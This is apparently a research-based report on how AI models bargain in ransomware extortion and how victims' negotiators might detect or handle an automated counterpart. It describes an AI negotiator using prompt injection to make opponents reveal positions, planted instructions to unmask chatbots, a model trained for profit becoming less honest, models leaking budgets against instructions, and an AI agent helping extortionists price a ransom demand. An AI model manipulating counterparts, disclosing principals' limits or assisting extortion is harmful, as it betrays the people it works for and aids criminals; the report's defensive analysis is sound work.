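A company still takes a risk if it leaves its insurance policy where intruders can find it. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,800 negotiations each, against a programmed opponent whose hidden limit, urgency and temperament the researchers controlled. Claude Opus 4.7 barely improved when given the correct probabilities for these hidden facts, but when given the facts themselves, it did better than a calculated best strategy. So a strong model can exploit an exact limit, at least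 against an opponent that follows fixed rules. In extortion, a person can also read a model's summary of the files and set the demand.

Training can also change how a model bargains. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) to maximise its profit, and it got much better prices and became less honest. In one version, the trained seller pushed the average price above the most the buyer should have paid.

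#### Warmth

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on tone. The MIT team recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for AI negotiators, then had every negotiator face every other. The roughly 120,000 negotiations covered a tenancy, a job offer and the sale of a chair. Another model scored each set of instructions for warmth and for dominance.

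Warm negotiators reached agreement more often but got less for themselves when they did, while dominant ones got more. The negotiator that claimed the most value got its opponents to reveal their positions through prompt injection, which means putting text into a message that the other model mistakes for an instruction. Its opponents' ratings of the experience put it in the bottom 4% of the field. If a company let a model negotiate its ransom, an extortionist could use the same trick to learn the most the company would pay.

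All of those negotiators ran on GPT-4o-mini, a weak bargainer. In *TERMS-Bench* it captured 19% of the available gain, less than a simple program that gave up 1% of its remaining bargaining room with each offer. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, captured 69%. But stronger models are sensitive to tone as well. All 13 models did slightly worse, by 1 to 6 percentage points of the available gain, when the programmed opponent's words revealed its temperament, even though its offers didn't change and the extra information should have helped. Friendly language led them to concede too much. The effect shrank when the researchers used real products with known prices, which suggests that a reliable reference price protects a model somewhat. A victim's stolen financial records might do the same for an extortionist's model.

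#### Anchors and eagerness to settle

Models also tend to make deals. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models run a simulated business for a year and buy from simulated suppliers. Every model reached a deal in at least 96% of the negotiations it completed with honest suppliers. None got a supplier down to its lowest price. On a scale where accepting the supplier's first quote scores 0.50, the models scored between 0.596 and 0.811, so the weakest gained little by haggling.

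People seem to bargain harder than language models. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), both played the same trading game, and the models negotiated conservatively and accepted most offers. An automated extortionist that bargained this way would give larger discounts than a person would. A criminal could presumably correct some of this with firmer instructions, since the dominant negotiators in the MIT competition got better terms.

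#### Deadlines

An extortionist sets a deadline to frighten the victim, but it can also affect the software that enforces it. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) gave pairs of models four to six minutes to agree on a job offer. When two copies of a GPT-5.1 model learned of the time limit only at the start, they closed 4% of 300 negotiations. When each message also showed the time remaining, they closed 32%. With a limit on the number of turns instead of the time, the same model closed at least 98%, so it could clearly negotiate but didn't act as though time was running out when the limit was in minutes.

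A plain reminder to hurry worked even better than the countdown. Among the other models, GPT-4.1 closed 45% of deals without a countdown and 72% with one, while one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed none either way. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tested 17 open models acting for a user and found that urgent language from the other side barely changed how often they succeeded. Sehgal and colleagues had no human comparison group, and a ransom deadline lasts days, so the 4% is a poor guide to extortion. Their study is still useful because it shows that a model may ignore a deadline unless something keeps reminding it, and a criminal's chat page can easily display a countdown.

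#### Broken budgets

A model that ignores its budget is a greater risk to the victim's side. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) paired nine older models as buyers and sellers of real products, from electronics to houses, and gave the buyers five different budgets. Depending on the model, buyers went over budget in 0.36% to 11.76% of cases, and only when the budget was below the retail price. Newer models follow such limits better. In *TERMS-Bench*, seven of the 13 models never committed a serious breach, and the worst did so in about 2% of negotiations.

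AI buyers with larger budgets bargained less and accepted offers sooner, even when they stayed within budget. Some revealed their budget to the seller despite instructions not to, and the seller then based its offers on that figure, occasionally asking more than the retail price. A model given a company's insurance limit could likewise bargain too little over a ransom and reveal the limit to the extortionist.

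### Why a ransom is different from a chair

In most of these bargaining games, a player who walks away is no worse off than before. A ransomware victim who walks away still has encrypted files or faces a leak, both caused by the other side. A buyer can also expect to receive the item, while a company paying for silence gets a promise it can't check. Some victims would refuse a price they could afford because they object to funding criminals or because the payment would break the law, and an ordinary bargaining score doesn't account for either reason.

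Most of the experiments also used models on both sides. Vaccaro and colleagues collected 1,550 negotiations between their AI negotiators and 259 people, and found that people and models rated the same kinds of experience similarly (a correlation of 0.54). But they hadn't finished collecting that data, and the ratings measure how people felt about the talks, not how much they conceded. A frightened manager with lawyers and an insurer on the phone may respond to warmth or a countdown differently from a volunteer buying a chair in an experiment.

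The difference is clearest in how often talks succeed. Current models nearly always reach a deal when one is possible, while only about a fifth of Coveware's cases in the third quarter of 2026 ended in payment. In some of the rest, there may have been no price that suited both sides, and in others the victim had probably decided not to pay anybody, so a more skilful chatbot can't do much in either situation.

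### What payment figures can't show

If automation mainly gave extortionists better information, more victims would probably pay, and they would pay more. If it mainly made small victims worth pursuing, there would probably be more payments in total but a lower median. The median payment in Coveware's cases rose from $150,000 to $400,000 in a single quarter of 2026, which seems to fit the first pattern, but the low payment rate does not. Because these are one firm's cases, a few different clients or a different mix of criminal groups could also explain the jump, and the figures don't show whether a model read the files or wrote the messages.

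Automation can make extortion more profitable even while the payment rate falls. Suppose a group attacks 100 large companies and 30 of them pay $400,000 each. It then buys a chatbot and attacks 200 small firms as well, of which 40 pay $8,000 each. The group's payment rate drops from 30% to 23%, and its median payment drops from $400,000 to $8,000. But the small firms add $310,000 in profit after chatbot costs of $50 per conversation. With human negotiators at $2,000 per case, the group would have lost $80,000 on the same 200 firms.

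A response firm might see none of this, because few companies would hire specialists over an $8,000 demand. Its figures would still show 30% and $400,000. Published rates also differ in what they include. Compass Security's 17% rate for LockBit would be under 8% if it included victims who never made contact.

Payments also depend on factors other than whether the extortionist's negotiator is automated. Better backups reduce the most a victim will pay, and so does knowing that extortion groups keep data they promised to delete. If those changes cut payments while AI raised them, total payments could rise or fall. To measure AI's effect, researchers would need to compare victims of similar size and with similar backups, and know which of them negotiated with an automated system and which with a person.

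## How to tell whether the counterpart is automated

Learning that a chatbot is writing the messages doesn't change a victim's backups, payment ceiling or legal duties. It could change only a few decisions, so a negotiator should work out which ones before trying to find out whether the counterpart is automated.

Knowing whether the counterpart is automated could help a negotiator decide whom to ask for a concession. A chatbot instructed to hold a minimum price probably couldn't have agreed to the $5,000 that the breast cancer charity's attackers accepted. A plea for special treatment has to reach someone with the authority to grant it. But a junior criminal may have no more authority than a chatbot, and a negotiator doesn't need to know which one is reading to ask who can approve a lower figure.

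Knowing whether the counterpart is automated also helps the victim decide whether to stall in the hope of wearing the other side down. Stalling may work on a person who has other victims to deal with, but against a chatbot it exhausts only the victim's own staff. If the victim is stalling to gain time to restore its backups, it doesn't matter whether a person or a chatbot is replying.

Asking to deal with a person may not help the victim. Language models accepted most offers in bargaining experiments, so the victim might get a better price from a chatbot than from the experienced criminal who replaces it. The victim's negotiator has little reason to ask for someone else while offers are bringing the price down, but does have a reason if the counterpart keeps repeating the same figure. Testing whether the counterpart is automated isn't worthwhile in either case, because the result wouldn't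 change what the negotiator does.

### Reply times and working hours

A chatbot can answer a long message within seconds at any hour, which a person can't keep up for long. Slow replies are much weaker evidence of a human, because criminals can delay a chatbot's replies to imitate reading and typing. Jones and Bergen (2025) added such delays in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, where models posed as people in chats with human participants.

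A fast reply shows that software sent it, but not that the software is an AI agent. For *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) ran decoy servers (honeypots) to look for AI agents among hackers. The agents they tested beforehand typically responded within 1.7 seconds, but so did most of the ordinary attack software that reached the decoys. A scripted greeting on a ransom chat page would arrive just as quickly.

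Working hours are also an unreliable sign of automation. A group with negotiators in two time zones can answer around the clock, and a chatbot that refers hard questions to a person may stop replying while that person sleeps.

Timing is more informative when an analyst compares it with the work each response required, as Bitdefender did for the commands in the 3AM attack on British schools. According to Baciu, in one sequence on 13 September 2026 the attacker took 49 seconds to change one part of a command, then 47 seconds to rewrite it completely for a different tool. Simpler commands earlier that day had come two to sixteen minutes apart, about the pace of a person reading the output.

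The commands also contained a mistake typical of a model. One request to the schools' backup software used a port and a login method that don't match the manufacturer's documentation, as if the writer had relied on memory. Coker (2026) reports in *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics* that the attack lasted from 10 to 19 September and encrypted 37 machines, and that Bitdefender expects more attacks with this division of labour in 2027.

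All of this concerns the intrusion, not the ransom talks. Bitdefender also couldn't rule out that a person was copying text between the model and the schools' network. If a person did the same in a ransom chat, the counterpart wouldn't be automated.

A negotiator could still use the method. If the counterpart takes as long to write "no" as to write a detailed answer about the stolen files, software may be writing both. But a chat gives the negotiator less to measure than a series of failed commands would. A human extortionist may take six hours to reply because they are asleep, busy with another victim or trying to cause alarm. One with prepared answers can respond to a difficult question immediately.

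### Fluent English

GuidePoint Security noted that an extortionist's English no longer reveals much about where they live. A fluent message could come from a native speaker, a chatbot, or someone who speaks no English and pastes in a model's draft. Anyone checking whether sanctions forbid a payment should therefore give the prose very little weight as evidence of where the group is based.

Grammatical mistakes don't show that the counterpart is human. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to make frequent grammatical errors so that it would seem human. A consistently polished style is also weak evidence of automation, since a human affiliate can produce it by running every message through the same model or copying from a playbook.

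Many detectors of machine-written text use a language model to score how predictable each token (a word or part of a word) is, then average the scores. They flag a text if its average passes a threshold, because machine-written text tends to be more predictable.

Detectors of machine-written text work badly on short messages. *How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) tested three detectors on passages of 10 to 200 tokens, setting the threshold at each length to wrongly flag about 5% of human texts. The best detector caught 59% of machine-written texts at 200 tokens, 22% at 50 tokens, and 10.5% at 10 tokens, which is about the length of a short chat message.

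A threshold set on long passages can cause many more errors on short ones. Suppose 5% of human texts of 200 tokens exceed the threshold, which puts it about 1.6 standard deviations above the human average. Averages of only 10 scores vary about 4.5 times as much, so the same threshold is now less than 0.4 standard deviations above the human average, and about 36% of human texts would exceed it. Janga and Zhan measured 29% for their best detector. Their other two detectors rarely misclassified human texts at that length, because short human texts scored lower on average, but their already weak ability to detect machine text got worse.

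The choice of detector also matters a great deal. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) found that a detector called RADAR flagged 61% of 50-word human texts as machine-written, at a threshold meant to flag 1%. Another detector kept false alarms at 1% but caught only 32% of machine-written texts at that length, down from 72% for longer ones. They also cite earlier work in which detectors flagged more than 60% of English essays by non-native writers. An extortionist writing in a second language without a model's help could easily set off such a detector.

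Some results on short texts are better. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested a detector on Kazakh text and found that it wrongly flagged 26.9% of 50-word human texts. Adding shorter texts to its training cut that rate to 13.2%, and also setting the threshold by length cut it to 1.3%, while the detector still caught 67% of machine-written excerpts. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports on three detectors trained on scientific writing of fixed lengths. At 125 characters, they ranked a machine-written text above a human one 93% to 98% of the time.

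To build a reliable detector for ransom chats, researchers would need many messages labelled as written by people or by chatbots. Leaked chats don't have those labels. A detector trained on other kinds of text may fail badly, since Janga and Zhan found that a single threshold for 50-token texts wrongly flagged 13.2% of human-written Wikipedia passages but only 0.8% of news. A negotiator can join several messages to give the detector more text, but the combined text may mix a form letter, an affiliate's own words and a model's draft.

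Even a perfect detector could not distinguish an automated negotiator from a criminal who asks a model for a draft, reads it and sends it, because a model wrote the words in both cases. Janga and Zhan recommend that a detector report when it has too little text to judge, and that nobody base a decision about an individual on a short-text detector alone. A negotiator who still uses a detector should keep the chat off public detection websites, because it contains the victim's offers.

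### How well people can tell

People are often no better than software at telling whether a counterpart is automated. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, each judge chatted with a person and a model simultaneously for five minutes, then decided which was the person. When GPT-4.5 had instructions to play a particular kind of person, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, so they did far worse than chance. Without that persona, they picked it 36% of the time. Judges relied heavily on style, and familiarity with chatbots didn't consistently help them.

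More time helped somewhat. Temtsin and colleagues describe a follow-up by the same researchers with 396 conversations of 15 minutes each. Judges correctly identified the model 44% of the time when it was Llama 3.1 and 41% when it was GPT-5, which is still worse than guessing. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, the university's students did slightly better than people recruited online, possibly because they could ask about the campus and other shared experiences, but a victim shares very little with an extortionist.

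Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result. Their judges had no time limit and typically talked for about 12 minutes, and 36 of 37 identified GPT-4-Turbo correctly. The judges may have had an easier task, because that model is older and was instructed to write formally. Their accuracy did not clearly depend on the length of the conversation, which weakens the argument that the lack of a time limit explains the result.

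Ransom negotiations last for days, which should make a machine easier to spot. But both experiments gave judges a person to compare with the model and told them that exactly one of the two was a machine. A negotiator has only one counterpart, which may or may not be a machine. Human extortionists can also sound robotic. LockBit's affiliates often sounded like customer support, so a negotiator looking for robotic behaviour will often find it in people too.

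### Memory, detail and changes of style

Exact recall of earlier offers is not a reliable sign of a chatbot. A chatbot with access to the whole conversation can quote an offer from four days ago to the dollar, but so can an affiliate who scrolls up. Contradictions are no more reliable as a sign of a person, although human negotiators may contradict themselves when they change shifts or paste a form letter that doesn't fit the case, as Akira seems to have done.

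Models lose track as well, so a counterpart that forgets the last offer could be a tired person or a chatbot missing the start of the chat. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) notes that some programs for running agents remove older material when too much builds up, after which the agent may fetch the same information again. In the paper's tests, one agent gave a decoy service 69 differently written names for the model it ran on.

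Detailed knowledge of the stolen files, like FulcrumSec's, is good evidence that a person or a model has read them, but it doesn't show which one is writing the messages. A criminal can ask a model to summarize the files, then quote from the summary in messages they write themselves. The detail matters more to the victim than its source, because it shows which bluffs will fail.

A sudden change of style might mean that a chatbot has handed over to a person, as Urosevic reports, or that one criminal has handed over to another. It might also mean that an affiliate has run out of prepared text, or that a person has just started using a model. A negotiator can use the change without knowing its cause. If it comes just after a large offer, a new writer with more authority may have taken over, so it is a good time to repeat a request that was refused earlier.

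### What a positive result is worth

Suppose that 30% of counterparts are automated, and that a negotiator has a test that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of people. Among 100 counterparts, the test would flag 24 of the 30 that are automated and 7 of the 70 people. A flagged counterpart is therefore about 77% likely to be automated (24 of 31), and an unflagged one is about 9% likely to be (6 of 69).

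Nobody knows whether 30% is right, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Share of all counterparts that are automated | Chance that a flagged counterpart is automated |
|---|---|
| 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 30% | 77% |
| 60% | 92% |

If 5% of counterparts are automated, most of those the test flags are people, even though the test is as accurate as before. Quorum Cyber says it "often" meets chatbots at first, but that doesn't narrow the range of possible shares much. The share must vary by group, so a response firm's own records on a particular group would be a better guide than any overall figure.

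In about three months around the start of 2025, Reworr and Volkov's decoy servers recorded 8,130,731 attempted intrusions, of which just 8 looked as though they might involve an AI agent. A test that wrongly flagged one attempt in a thousand would have raised about 8,100 false alarms, so even a small false-alarm rate matters when agents are rare. These figures predate the attacks by agents described earlier, and they count attempts on servers, so they don't measure the share of ransom chats that involve an agent.

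The 10% false-alarm rate is also too low if the test relies on prose. Suppose half of the 70 people paste in text from a model, and the test flags 80% of them, the same rate as for chatbots. It would then flag 28 of those 35 people and about 3.5 of the other 35. Adding the 24 flagged chatbots makes 55.5 flagged counterparts, of which only 43% are automated, compared with the original 77%.

Combining signals helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. If a counterpart flagged by one test is 77% likely to be automated, a flag from a second, equally accurate test would raise that to 96%, provided the two tests made their mistakes independently. But a detector's score and a negotiator's impression of unusually smooth English both respond to the same pasted draft. Suppose the second test flags half of the people whom the first wrongly flagged, and 90% of the automated counterparts that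 the first caught. The probability then rises only to 86%. If the second test repeats the first one's results, it stays at 77%. Timing would add more to a judgement about the prose than a second judgement about the prose, although a busy group with good scripts could produce both signals without a chatbot.

Negotiators can't calculate these figures exactly for a real case, because nobody has measured the error rates on ransom chats and victims rarely find out whether they guessed right.

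### Asking and probing

The methods so far require only observation. A negotiator can also try to draw out a revealing reply, for instance by asking a direct question, making an unusual request or planting instructions (prompt injection).

Research on identifying models makes detection look promising. Pasquini and colleagues built decoy services that gave an attacking agent what it wanted only after it named its model or wrote some text. Choosing among 15 known models, they identified the right one in 90% to 92% of attacks, mostly because agents gave their real names. Using the writing alone, they were right in 36% to 54% of attacks, compared with 7% for guessing. When they instructed some models to give false names, the names became useless, but the writing still helped identify the models.

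That method assumes that an agent is attacking and identifies the model that runs it. A negotiator has to decide whether there is a model at all, and can't make the extortionist fill in forms. Other methods rely on asking the model chosen questions. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) describes several of them, and *AdaptPrint* (2026) describes one that chooses each question according to the previous answer. These methods suit someone testing a commercial service, who can safely ask many strange questions. If a negotiator did the same, the extortionist might publish the victim's customer data.

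A strange question meant to test for a chatbot may offend a human negotiator. GuidePoint warns that individual operators may act erratically, with dire consequences for the victim. Suppose a deal at $190,000 would save the manufacturer from the earlier example $300,000, leaving it $110,000 better off. If a test question has a 5% chance of ending the talks, it costs $5,500 on average, so it is worth asking only if knowing whether the counterpart is a chatbot is worth more than that. Politely asking to speak to whoever can approve the price carries much less risk and may achieve the same thing.

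Planted instructions are riskier. They worked in the MIT competition, but only against a weak model. Pasquini and colleagues found them unreliable against the strongest current models, and warn that the instructions immediately alert the attacker to a trap. A person who found a planted instruction in the chat, or whose chatbot reported it, would know that the victim was trying to manipulate the talks.

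Messages meant to trick a chatbot into revealing itself can also create legal trouble. Pasquini and colleagues describe decoys that run code on the attacker's machine as a form of hacking back, and for that reason don't consider them generally usable. Text that only tries to make a chatbot reveal itself is much milder. But a negotiator may not know which tools the chatbot can use, and an instruction that led it to open files or run commands could affect another victim's computers. The victim's lawyer should decide whether to send such a message.

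The counterpart's reply to planted instructions may be misleading. Reworr and Volkov concluded that one attacker who obeyed their planted text was probably a person who had happened to go along with it, because the attacker often took more than ten seconds between commands. A counterpart that ignores the instructions is just as hard to identify. Developers increasingly train models to ignore planted text, so a negotiator who took a refusal as proof of a person might spend days trying to tire out a chatbot.

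## Using rapport, deadlines and concessions

A negotiator has to answer an extortionist's messages even without knowing who is writing them. Most advice on how to reply comes from police work with hostage takers and from bargaining experiments, and it covers rapport, deadlines and concessions. None of the research involved ransomware. How much of it applies depends on how closely the hostage takers and experiment volunteers resemble a criminal who writes without AI help, a criminal who asks a model for advice, or an automated negotiator.

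### Rapport

Many police negotiators learn a method from the FBI's Crisis Negotiation Unit. *Crisis (hostage) Negotiation* (Vecchi, Van Hasselt and Romano, 2005) calls it the Behavioral Change Stairway Model, and later versions are called the Behavioral Influence Stairway Model. The negotiator listens actively, shows empathy, builds rapport, gains influence and only then gets the person to change their behavior. Each step is supposed to depend on the ones before it.

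Negotiators are trained to follow that order. Vecchi and colleagues reviewed current practice and suggested role-play exercises for teaching it, but they didn't test whether the steps have to come in sequence. *Temporal Dynamics of Behavioural Change in Crisis Negotiation*, a master's thesis by van der Klok (2023), later tested this. Participants imagined standing on a bridge and contemplating suicide while a negotiator sent them prewritten text messages. According to *Traditional Crisis Negotiation Models*, an article from CREST, a British research centre on security threats, 55% agreed to move to safety when the negotiator worked through the steps first, and 32% when the negotiator asked straight away. Asking early and failing didn't seem to harm the relationship. CREST also reports a survey of 84 negotiators from 14 countries, 78% of whom had sometimes got quick results by skipping steps.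 So following the order probably helps, but it isn't always necessary.

The bigger obstacle to using the stairway on an extortionist is that it is designed for people in crisis. Vecchi and colleagues describe most hostage takers as emotional, irrational and no longer able to cope, so the negotiator's main job is to calm them until they can think clearly again. A ransomware affiliate has usually planned the crime and chosen a price, so calming that person achieves little. But the police method also aims to buy time and gather intelligence, and a ransom negotiator needs both.

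#### Matching the other side's style

A second line of research looks at linguistic style matching, which is how closely two speakers match in the kinds of words they use. Taylor and Thomas measured it in *Linguistic Style Matching and Negotiation Outcome*, using transcripts of nine American hostage incidents. Talks ended four of them peacefully. Taylor and Thomas split each incident into six equal periods and had a program count how often each speaker used 18 kinds of words, such as articles, negations and words for positive emotion. They correlated the police negotiator's scores with the hostage taker's. The average correlation was 0.46 in the four successful cases and 0.05 in the other five.

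Nine cases is a very small sample, and the matching may have resulted from success rather than caused it. Two people working out a surrender tend to talk about the same things in the same way, whatever made them cooperate. Matching from one message to the next hardly differed between the successful and unsuccessful cases (0.05 against 0.04), which gives little support to copying each phrase. The hostage taker more often set the style in the failed cases, with negations and talk of differences, while the police more often set it in the successful ones. If that pattern is causal, a negotiator shouldn't mirror hostility.

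Swaab, Maddux and Sinaceur (2011), in *Early words that work*, tested whether copying the other side's language improves a negotiator's results. They had 66 business students in Thailand negotiate a job offer in pairs by online chat. They told some of the students playing the recruiter to copy the other person's wording, jargon and emoticons in the first ten minutes, and others to do so in the last ten. The early copiers earned 6,182 points on average, the late copiers 4,345, and recruiters with no such instruction 4,691. Early copying also beat late copying in a second experiment with 48 executives, apparently because it made the other side more trusting.

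These results are weaker than they look. Each group in Thailand had only about 11 pairs, and the early copiers said afterwards that they had copied 35% of the time in the first ten minutes and 28% in the last, a very small difference. The job offer also had eight parts that the two sides could trade against each other, so trust could lead them to a deal that suited both. A ransom negotiation is mostly about one number, which leaves little room for such trades.

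Ireland and Henderson (2014), in *Language Style Matching, Engagement, and Impasse in Negotiations*, found that matching language style had a drawback when people cared only about their own gain. They gave 64 pairs 20 minutes to settle four issues by instant message. Pairs with more similar styles were more sociable, but they concentrated less on the task and reached an impasse more often. Differences in power may explain some of the disagreement between studies. In *The Cooperation Link* (2019), mimicry in competitive talks was associated with better results when one side had more power than the other, as is roughly the case when a ransomware victim negotiates with an extortionist. A negotiator might reasonably match the extortionist's message length and vocabulary at the start, but shouldn't expect much from it.

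Style probably matters even less when messages pass through a model. A criminal who pastes the victim's reply into a model and reads its analysis may never notice the tone. If a model wrote the criminal's message, a victim who copies the phrasing is matching the model's style rather than the criminal's. A victim can't win the trust of an automated negotiator, although friendly wording did lead language models to concede slightly too much in the bargaining tests described earlier.

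#### The price of warmth

Friendly buyers can end up paying more when they negotiate with people. Jeong, Minson and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating with Warmth in Distributive Negotiations Is Surprisingly Counterproductive*, compared friendly and firm wording while holding the first offer constant. They posed as iPhone buyers on Craigslist, a classified ads site, and firm messages won larger discounts. They then had pairs haggle over an antique sugar bowl in a laboratory. Friendly buyers paid 15% more on average, according to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (2022), and the people on the other side were just as satisfied with firm negotiators as with friendly ones. Most people expect friendliness to win better deals and leave the other side more satisfied.

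Francesca Gino, one of the paper's four authors, has faced accusations of falsifying data in other work and denies them. The other three say Gino collected none of the data for this paper. Their statement is on Many Co-Authors, a site that records who collected the data for Gino's papers.

The result seems to contradict Moty Cristal, a veteran hostage negotiator at the response firm Sygnia, who advises victims to stay approachable. He tells them to avoid negative language and never to say outright that they won't pay (Jackson, 2025, *Don’t Respond to Ransomware Attackers With AI, Experts Say*). Criminals who feel disrespected may encrypt more machines or wipe the data. But Jeong and colleagues found that firm and friendly messages differed mainly in length and politeness, and a negotiator can be brief without being insulting. A short, calm message with no apologies would be consistent with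 both the result and Cristal's advice.

Cristal sometimes plays a role other than the calm professional. Bloomberg Law's *The Israeli Hostage Negotiator Who Outsmarts Ransomware Hackers* (2025) describes a 2015 case in which criminals had stolen data from several currency trading companies. Cristal answered them on WhatsApp as "Helena", a European executive who grew more and more flustered while begging them to lower the price. An invented character is now easier to expose, because an extortionist whose model has read the stolen staff list can soon find out that no Helena works there.

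Extortionists can build rapport too. The messages in van der Klok's experiment were fixed in advance, but participants still had medium to high trust in the negotiator. A chatbot that adapts to each reply could probably earn at least as much trust, and a frightened manager might come to see it as an ally. This is a good reason to have one person write to the extortionist and another decide what to pay.

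### Deadlines

People tend to settle late. Williams found in 1983 that 70% of the court cases in one sample settled in the last 30 days before trial, and 13% on the day of the trial. In *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (1988), Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker found that agreements in laboratory bargaining games also bunched near the end of the allotted time. Changes to the game affected that bunching far less than they affected other features of the outcome.

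A tight deadline doesn't necessarily get a better price for whoever sets it, even if agreement comes late. *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines* reports an experiment that varied the time pressure on pairs of negotiators. Their first proposals, concessions and settlements were very similar at every level of pressure, but pairs under more pressure failed to agree more often, especially if their first proposals had clashed badly. If extortion works the same way, a group that demands $1 million and allows two days for payment is mainly raising its chance of getting nothing.

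A deadline can still pressure one side into conceding more than the other. Karrass (2015) describes a doctoral experiment with 120 professionals who kept their concessions under control for most of the session. Tension rose when the announcements of the last three minutes began, and many settled with minutes or seconds left. In Karrass's negotiation classes, one side often makes large concessions at that point that the other doesn't return. The side that concedes less near the deadline usually does better. Karrass gives no figures for this last observation and sells courses on the subject, but it suggests that deciding on a final offer before the last day is an easy precaution.

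In laboratory negotiations, a deadline binds both sides and both lose when it passes, whereas an extortionist sets the deadline and can reset it. But once a group has let the deadline pass and published the files, it can no longer charge that victim for keeping them secret, and it gains only a warning to future victims. The time groups allow varies widely. In *The Generational Shift in Cyber Extortion*, an article by the insurer Brit, Bill Hardin of the consulting firm Charles River Associates describes some groups that give ten days and others that threaten to name the victim after two.

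A human extortionist may grant an extension if given a reason and a new date. One who consults a model might be advised to refuse, but still makes the decision. A chatbot that negotiates on its own may agree to wait, but the countdown on the page, and perhaps the publication of the files, may run on separate software that it doesn't control. A negotiator who suspects this should ask for an extension early and then check that the displayed countdown has changed.

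Victims also need to be careful about which of their own deadlines they reveal. If the manufacturer from the earlier example writes that its board meets on Friday, the extortionist learns when to expect a decision and may not press for one before then. But if the manufacturer writes that it will lose a contract unless it ships an order by Friday, the extortionist learns when delay will start to hurt and has a strong reason to stop replying until Thursday.

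#### Clocks borrowed from the law

Extortionists also use deadlines set by law. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, requires companies to report many breaches of personal data within 72 hours. America's Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to disclose serious incidents within four business days. Unit 42's *Out of the Crypt* (2026) reports that criminals use these deadlines to force a negotiation before the victim has finished working out what happened.

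The tactic depends on the victim confusing three clocks:

| Clock | When it starts | Does paying stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| The extortionist's countdown | Whenever the extortionist chooses | Probably, if the group keeps its word |
| GDPR report to a regulator, 72 hours | When the company becomes aware of the breach | No |
| SEC disclosure, four business days | When the company decides that the incident is material to investors | No |

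Neither legal deadline requires a finished investigation. Under the GDPR, a company can report what it knows and add the rest in stages. The SEC's four days begin when the company judges the incident material. It may not delay that judgement unreasonably, but it can amend the disclosure later. The SEC disclosure is public, so the extortionist can read it. Beyond what the law requires, it should contain nothing that would help them set the ransom.

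Reporting a breach to the regulator on time removes the extortionist's threat to report it. If the company pays and conceals the breach instead, the extortionist can also demand money to keep the concealment secret.

A company must report a data theft whether or not it pays the extortionist, and its customers can sue over the theft even if the files never appear online. A payment could save only the part of the cost that depends on publication. Unit 42 puts the average cost of a data-theft extortion at $5.08 million and blames privacy law and lawsuits for much of that, but it goes too far when it argues that penalties are now so severe that the rules compel companies to pay.

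### Concessions

An extortionist can infer a limit from a series of offers even if no message mentions one. Suppose the manufacturer offers $60,000, then $90,000, $105,000 and $112,500. Each increase is half the one before, so the offers are approaching $120,000, which an experienced criminal would sense and a model could calculate. The offers don't reveal the manufacturer's real ceiling of $300,000.

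Now suppose it offers $60,000, $65,000, $75,000 and $110,000. The last figure is slightly lower than in the first sequence, but each increase is larger than the one before. The extortionist learns that waiting brings larger concessions, and will presumably wait again. People without a plan tend to make offers in this pattern when they face a deadline.

The reason for an offer matters as well as the amount. If the victim raises an offer because the extortionist repeated a threat, the victim has shown that threats work. It is safer to raise it in exchange for something, such as a full list of the stolen files or three more days, and to justify the amount by what the payment would buy. For example, "Two of the five test files failed to open" is a reason the extortionist can check, and it reveals nothing about how much money the victim has.

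An extortionist who makes threats early may still be willing to compromise. Giebels and Taylor (2009) compared hostage takers from low-context cultures, where people tend to say what they mean, with those from high-context cultures, where more goes unsaid. The low-context group made more threats, especially in the first half of the talks, but also used more arguments and tended to respond to the negotiator's arguments with compromise. The high-context group was more likely to answer a threat with a threat. A ransom negotiator rarely knows the extortionist's culture, so threatening back is risky. Showing anger carries a similar risk. In one bargaining experiment, people made more extreme demands of a negotiator who deliberately showed negative emotion than of one who seemed pleased or neutral.

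A pause can help after a low offer. Grimm and Mengel found in 2011 that people were considerably more willing to accept a low take-it-or-leave-it offer after a break of about ten minutes. An extortionist who is insulted by a $60,000 offer in the morning might be willing to discuss it in the afternoon. A pause could just as easily make a bad demand more acceptable to the victim's managers, so they should write down their limit first. A chatbot does not get angry, so it does not benefit from the break.

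Hardin's comments to Brit are the best clue to how automated negotiators make concessions. Hardin reports that some groups now use bots in ransom discussions, and that the bots' language is "very formulaic" and "percentage based". According to Hardin, the team got sizeable discounts from the bots until the criminals adjusted the software. Hardin doesn't say how many cases this covers or how the team knew it was dealing with bots.

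If a counterpart follows a formula, a negotiator can find it with small raises that add little to the offer. For example, a bot might open at $500,000 and cut its last figure by 10% whenever the victim raises its offer by any amount. After five raises it would be down to about $295,000, whether each raise was $2,000 or $20,000. A different bot might cut its price in proportion to the victim's raise, so tiny raises would achieve little. A negotiator can tell these apart by making one small raise and one slightly larger one and comparing the replies. The same test works on a person with a fixed bargaining habit, so the negotiator doesn't need to know whether the counterpart is a bot or a person.

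### What one reply gave away

In November 2026 Israel's Channel 12 News reported that an AI model had advised criminals between offers as they extorted a major Israeli company. Israel National News' *Using AI agent* (2026) attributes the attack to a group of Russian hackers, while NEWSru.co.il's *Российский хакер поручил ИИ взломать сеть израильской компании и вести торг* (2026) describes a single Russian hacker. Both rely on Channel 12 and on Gambit Security, the Israeli security firm that investigated the case. The hackers stole about half a million files, including financial reports, bank documents and executives' personal information. They asked an AI agent to study the company's finances, and it estimated that the company could pay around $500,000 and helped draft a demand for that amount.

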